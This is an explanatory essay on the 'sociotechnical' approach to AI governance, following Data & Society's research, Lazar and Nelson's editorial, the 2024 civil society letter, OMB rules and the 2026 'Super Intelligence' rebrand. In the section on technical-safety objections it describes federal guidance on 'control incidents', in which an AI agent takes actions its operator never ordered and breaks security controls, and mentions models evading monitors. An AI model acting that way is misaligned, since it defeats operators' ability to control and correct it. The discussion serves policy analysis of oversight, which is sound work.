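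The ban also fits poorly with the rest of the approach. If results depend on how an office uses a tool, two benefits agencies could get different results from the same software, and a researcher would want to examine both. OSTP came closer to this by comparing a system with the process it would replace.

Chen and Metcalf could reasonably reply that accuracy is a property engineers measure in a model, and that disregarding it does not mean disregarding all evidence. A fairly accurate system may still do great harm if claimants cannot find out why they lost their benefits, or if the officials who should correct its errors defer to it. Ben Green, a professor of information and public policy at the University of Michigan, takes this view in his book *Algorithmic Realism*. According to the summary in Hendrix's *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026), Green would judge an algorithm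 less by accuracy scores or fairness metrics than by its effects in the world. If accurate systems had repeatedly failed in benefits offices and courts, a general ban might be wiser than waiting for each new one to fail. A legislator who makes accuracy the test is also making a value judgement about which errors count and who must put up with them.

This reply defends the ban as a policy but doesn't show that the method leads to it. It also depends on a record of failures in those two sectors, but the explainer's three cases come from a hospital, home care and data labelling. The Blueprint is more useful here because it includes examples from policing.

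Chen and Metcalf thought that imprecise use had made "sociotechnical" an easy target in the culture war over AI, in which some people treat any concern about discrimination as hostile to innovation. They answered that the word was not a placeholder for "ethical", "good" or "woke", and that the approach was not tied to a particular set of issues.

Much of the sociotechnical approach does not depend on anyone's politics. The Tavistock researchers began by looking for ways to raise productivity, and the coal board could have used their findings to get more coal. A fiscal conservative could study electronic visit verification to find out whether it saved money. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* makes the similarly practical argument that looking at the whole system gives a risk manager more places to intervene, including an organisation's procedures and staff training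 as well as its data and models.

The question about power is different because it asks which inequalities are at play, which assumes that there are some. That is usually a safe assumption about an employer and a worker, but it directs attention to one kind of explanation before the research begins. The institute is open about its purposes. Its policy team's aims, listed in Data & Society's *Policy Engagement*, include challenging "industry-dominated narratives on innovation" and the coercive power of companies and states. Green likewise puts social justice in his subtitle. A researcher with such aims can still report accurately what happens in a hospital, just as a doctor who wants patients to live can still run a fair trial. But readers need to know which statements are findings and which are aims, and the companion lists both together as "policy recommendations".

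Calling the approach one method also overstates its unity. Elish and Watkins studied hospital staff at work. Nelson's current project, Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Narratives of AI, includes close reading of manifestos by technology investors, as she explained to Hendrix and Tucker in *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson* (2026). The two projects share a subject, but a reader would check their conclusions in quite different ways. The term "sociotechnical" indicates where a researcher should look, but not how to look or what to do about the result.

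### From research to policy

Data & Society kept producing briefs after the change of administration in 2025. According to its *Our Year in Review* (2025), a new series was meant to counter myths about AI and to ground policy in "empirical, sociotechnical evidence". Chen wrote on AI and efficiency, and he and Oduro opposed a ban on state regulation of AI. Kneese and Maia Woluchem disputed the idea that data centres would secure American prosperity, and asked who would lose if the investments failed. These subjects concern the economics and politics of a whole industry, where it is much harder to observe people using a system and trace what went wrong than it is with nurses and a sepsis alarm. The institute stayed closer to the explainer's method in a toolkit for assessing the impact of algorithms, which it published with accounts of its pilot projects.

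Data & Society's own researchers have studied whether any of this changes policy. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) examined two attempts to bring researchers and government together: the consortium that NIST assembled around its AI Safety Institute, and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, with which Data & Society does much of its policy work. In both cases, they found that "translating" findings into simpler language for officials, as academics are often urged to do, was not enough. Influence depended on building relationships and navigating settings where academics, officials and practitioners meet on unequal terms. They recommended that academics make more use of existing routes into government, which many may not know about.

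This finding concerns how researchers get policymakers to listen, and it comes from people with a stake in one of the two cases. It does not identify a rule or purchase that changed because a sociologist was involved. It also counts somewhat against the explainers, which themselves translate research for policymakers. Nelson's move from the institute's board to OSTP fits the finding better, since she brought the ideas into government by working there.

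Evidence from the states suggests that the ideas have not spread far. *Regulating AI* (2026), a paper by researchers in human-computer interaction, compared reports by state AI committees with the academic literature on risk. Academics stressed that the risks of AI were socio-technical, while the committees tended to treat risks in isolation. The committees may not have known the research, or they may have found separate risks easier to write laws about. For example, it is easier to draft a bill that penalizes deepfakes or leaks of personal data than one about the relationship between a hospital's software and its nurses.

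## The dispute with narrower ideas of AI safety and security

In July 2023, a few months after leaving OSTP, Alondra Nelson shifted her focus from automated decisions to the most advanced AI models. She and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, wrote an editorial in *Science* about who was deciding what "AI safety" meant. They feared that governments and companies were defining it too narrowly.

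### The editorial

Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued in steps:

1. Large language models had spread quickly, and people worried about advanced AI were looking to the field of AI safety for answers.
2. The big AI companies were supposedly investing heavily in this young field, yet they were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.
3. Governments were taking an interest too. The United Kingdom had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning a summit.
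4. Research priorities were therefore taking shape, but the prevailing technical agenda could not address critical questions.
5. Only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

The argument depends on the fourth step, because the first three explain the urgency but don't show that technical research is inadequate. A company can neglect its moderators and still do good work on controlling models. A summary on Lazar's website, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, gives the reason for the fourth step most clearly. It places the risks of AI as a technical system within the larger sociotechnical systems around it. On this view, a researcher who examines only the model will misjudge the danger. Bad medical advice from a chatbot, for example, does more harm where people cannot afford a doctor.

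Lazar and Nelson wanted to widen AI safety rather than reject it. They included potential dangers as well as current ones, and Lazar describes the editorial as a call for more work on "sociotechnical AI safety". Some critics, by contrast, regard the whole field as a distraction from discrimination and surveillance.

The weak point in the editorial's argument is the word "only". If a sociotechnical approach includes technical research, as Chen and Metcalf later said it must, nearly any sensible programme qualifies and the conclusion is hard to deny. If it means mainly social research, the conclusion is much bolder and the editorial's premises do not establish it. The first reading is more plausible, but it does not settle how much of the money should go to technical research and how much to social research.

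### The joint letter

Campaigners soon put that question to the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST. On 18 March 2024, as NIST faced budget cuts, 21 organisations wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the priorities of the new AI Safety Institute. Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, organised the letter, and the other signatories included unions, the ACLU, Mozilla and Consumer Reports.

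CDT's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024) accepted that new risks from advanced systems deserved some attention, but objected to addressing them while neglecting harms that were already occurring, such as biased medical treatment, arbitrary benefits decisions and wrongful arrests. It called the evidence for existential risk largely speculative, citing a letter in which the House science committee complained that research on the subject was often "self-referential".

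The groups' more interesting claim was that the two kinds of work use the same methods. Testing before deployment, assessing impact, measuring continuously and repairing harm are useful against a discriminatory algorithm, and the groups expected them to help against the hijacking of critical infrastructure too. An institute that learned to handle present harms would therefore be preparing for future ones. This is plausible for institutional tasks, such as deciding who must report a failure and who may stop a system. It is less plausible for the tests themselves, because an auditor who can find racial bias in a hospital's records does not necessarily know how to tell whether a model is evading its monitors.

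The groups asked NIST to adopt a "sociotechnical lens", which they defined as understanding the complex ways technologies interact with people and institutions. Two months later, Brian Chen, one of the letter's two contacts, called such definitions banal. The letter explains the idea better with an example about preventing cyberattacks, where testing software for vulnerabilities matters, but the habits of the people around it may matter as much or more.

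### Objections from technical safety

Some dangerous behaviour needs technical work wherever people use the model. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out voluntary guidance on what the three agencies call a "control incident". In such an incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and thereby breaks the operator's rules or security controls. (NSA is the National Security Agency and CISA the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.)

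To contain such an agent, developers need technical controls, reliable monitors and a way to shut the activity down, and the agencies' ten practices include all of these. Developers will not learn how to contain it by watching nurses or benefits officers. The guidance also makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as speculative, which the joint letter nearly did in 2024.

However, the same list also includes steps for developers to prepare their staff, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public. Monitoring is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on an alarm. The objection therefore shows that social research cannot replace technical safety work, but Lazar and Nelson's argument did not depend on that claim. The objection is stronger against the joint letter's order of priorities, because an institute that dealt with present harms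 before researching control would have started that research late.

Another objection is that a definition of safety covering every harm does not help anyone decide what to do first. The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the broad definition, which counts research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Many safety researchers and organisations use the term more narrowly, for either work on catastrophes from future systems or a branch of safety engineering. Funders who use a narrower definition have at least some basis for rejecting applications.

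The harms in the joint letter range from water use to military targeting, which makes it difficult to choose among them. The groups proposed beginning with harms that have already occurred. That rule favours good evidence, but it postpones any harm that might happen only once. A funder could instead multiply the probability of each harm by its severity, but people dispute the probability of the gravest harms. No definition of "safety" settles which harms should come first. A broad one only prevents a funder from dismissing a harm as outside the field before comparing it with the others.

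Critics can also say that "sociotechnical" describes the scope of an evaluation but doesn't provide a test. A safety engineer can report how often a model complies with dangerous requests. It is less clear what result would show that a product had failed a sociotechnical evaluation. Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (February 2024) recommended observation by quantitative, qualitative and mixed methods. These are ways of gathering evidence, and a regulator would still have to decide how bad the findings must be before a company has to act.

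The institute had come closer to a test eight months earlier. Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023) argued that people could act on the Blueprint's rights only under a system of accountability. Developers would have to test thoroughly for known possible harms before deployment and make the results public. An inspector could check whether a company had done both. But the requirement would not cover unforeseen harms, which Data & Society's fieldwork is best at finding.

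Technical evaluators have a similar problem, because a precise score may measure the wrong thing, as the healthcare-cost algorithm did. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that even well-executed model evaluations are insufficient, and that policymakers should ask whether they are intervening at the best point, with the right experts and tools. That question is useful before anyone chooses a test, but it still doesn't establish what result would count as passing.

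### Attempts to join the two

A workshop at Stanford combined the approaches. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, did the same. Its 14 authors include Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks; the machine-learning researcher David Krueger; and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation. People with such different concerns would be unlikely to have written a joint agenda if "sociotechnical" meant opposition to technical safety.

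The joint letter also cites work that takes a sociotechnical approach to safety and security. Its notes refer to a Google DeepMind paper on the sociotechnical safety evaluation of generative AI and to a 2019 framework for "sociotechnical security", which applies the approach to many kinds of threat and vulnerability.

In September 2024 the AI Safety Institute held a session with academics and campaigners, including Nelson's research group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The Institute for Advanced Study's published readout, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), recommends benchmarks and testing protocols that national safety institutes can share, and model evaluations that "include sociotechnical perspectives". It presents the two approaches as parts of one programme, but the wording is modest, because a perspective is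 easier to add to an evaluation than a requirement to study people using the system.

### Federal policy from 2023 to 2024

The word is most firmly established in federal policy in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature". NIST goes beyond the truism that social dynamics and human behaviour influence these systems. It adds that risks and benefits can arise from the interplay of technical aspects with how people use a system, who operates it and where. This is close to what the Tavistock researchers found in Durham.

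President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used different vocabulary. Its title used the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy", which included something for each camp. As the joint letter noted, the order directed NIST to address new risks from advanced models, but it also assigned the agency work on auditing, red-teaming and rules for the government's own uses of AI. The groups worried less about the order's text than about which of these tasks would get the staff.

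Ten days after the letter, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued a memo with the rules for government use of AI. It classed uses as "rights-impacting" if they could affect matters such as civil liberties, equal opportunity and access to government services, and as "safety-impacting" if they could affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. One system could be both. "Safety" here had little to do with models escaping human control, and even a simple program could be safety-impacting if it controlled a dam.

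For both groups, agencies had to assess the likely impact, test the system in realistic conditions, monitor it and train its operators. For rights-impacting uses, they also had to meet further requirements, including consulting affected communities, checking for discrimination and giving people a route to human review. Agencies that could not comply by December 2024 had to stop using the system unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. Much of this came from the same thinking as the Blueprint, in which OSTP had asked for such measures in 2022. OMB now required them, though only of federal agencies and with exemptions for national security. This was the sociotechnical idea's most practical success in Washington, and it did not depend on using the word "sociotechnical".

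### Changes since January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The Blueprint was non-binding, so there was nothing to revoke, but the new administration removed it from the White House website. Later changes more often altered names than duties.

| Date | Change of wording | Change in agencies' duties |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OMB replaces "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" with "high-impact" | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and appeals remain. Separate duties to look for discrimination and offer an opt-out go. |
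| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None for other agencies. The centre concentrates on national security and commercial standards. |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan calls for deletions from NIST's framework | NIST has to revise a document that remains voluntary. |
| September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" replaces "Artificial Intelligence" | Agencies must use the new name. Existing rules and contracts stand. |

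The April 2025 change had the most practical effect. An agency still had to examine a consequential system in use and let people appeal its decisions, but it no longer had a distinct duty to look for discrimination, which staff can easily miss if nobody tells them to check.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, but did not list "socio-technical" for removal. In March 2026, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) still listed the revision as one of the agency's tasks. In August 2026, the online framework still included NIST's socio-technical sentence, and a notice above it said that a revised version was in progress. No revision seems to have appeared by early December.

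The revision under the Action Plan could keep the sentence but weaken its meaning. A few lines later, NIST warns that AI can amplify "inequitable or undesirable outcomes for individuals and communities". If an editor cut that warning but left "socio-technical" in place, organisations following the framework would still study the social setting but would have less guidance on what to look for there.

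The Trump administration has addressed some social effects of AI. The Action Plan discusses how AI will shape education, work and the media, and NIST's tasks include testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the administration also asked Congress in March 2026 to protect children and deal with the effects of data centres on nearby communities. The administration's disagreement with Nelson and Data & Society is partly about which social effects matter and partly about who should control policy, since its proposal to Congress would also override some state AI laws.

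Nelson's arguments have moved in that direction. In May 2025 she resigned from the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, and objected in an essay for *Time* that political appointees' staff could overrule experts' decisions on research grants. In *Science* in January 2026, she argued that the administration's language of deregulation concealed an unusually interventionist technology policy. Both complaints, like the title of the 2023 editorial, are about who sets the terms.

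### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". The order's reasoning is that today's frontier systems do far more than imitate parts of human intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). But the order gives the new term the old legal meaning, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". That definition does not mention operators, institutions or any threshold of ability.

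The term "SI" therefore sounds grander than some of the software it covers. OCC (2026), a framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, applies it to credit decisions, customer service and fraud detection. The framework's headings include permitted uses, human control of decisions, governance and independent challenge. A bank that follows it must consider who uses the software and for what, as sociotechnical researchers have long recommended.

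Lawyers who read the order found little immediate change. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, called the change linguistic. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that earlier regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording and force. Adoption has been uneven. NIST's retitled topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" the day after the order. Giella found both names on the websites of several departments and reported that California's governor had told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

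The commitments companies made the same day are more substantive but impose nothing on agencies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and Trump planned a ten-member board to oversee safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

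Independent audits could improve on self-policing if the auditors have enough access. They would suit the problem of agents that break their operators' controls, because that problem begins with the developer. But only developers and a chipmaker signed the accord, so its commitments don't cover the hospitals, employers and benefits offices where much of the harm described in the Blueprint took place.

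NIST has continued to consider those other organisations. In May 2026 it gathered more than 400 people to discuss how to handle AI incidents. The report, announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It leaves some tasks for later, including clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Chen and Metcalf came to the same question through hospitals and home care, and NIST through cybersecurity.

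The order of September 2026 could still change the law as well as the vocabulary. It gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and any changes to existing statutes. If Congress confined the new term to the most capable models and rewrote existing laws around it, simpler systems could fall outside rules that now cover them. Kratsios also directs OSTP, which avoided that problem in 2022 by not defining AI.
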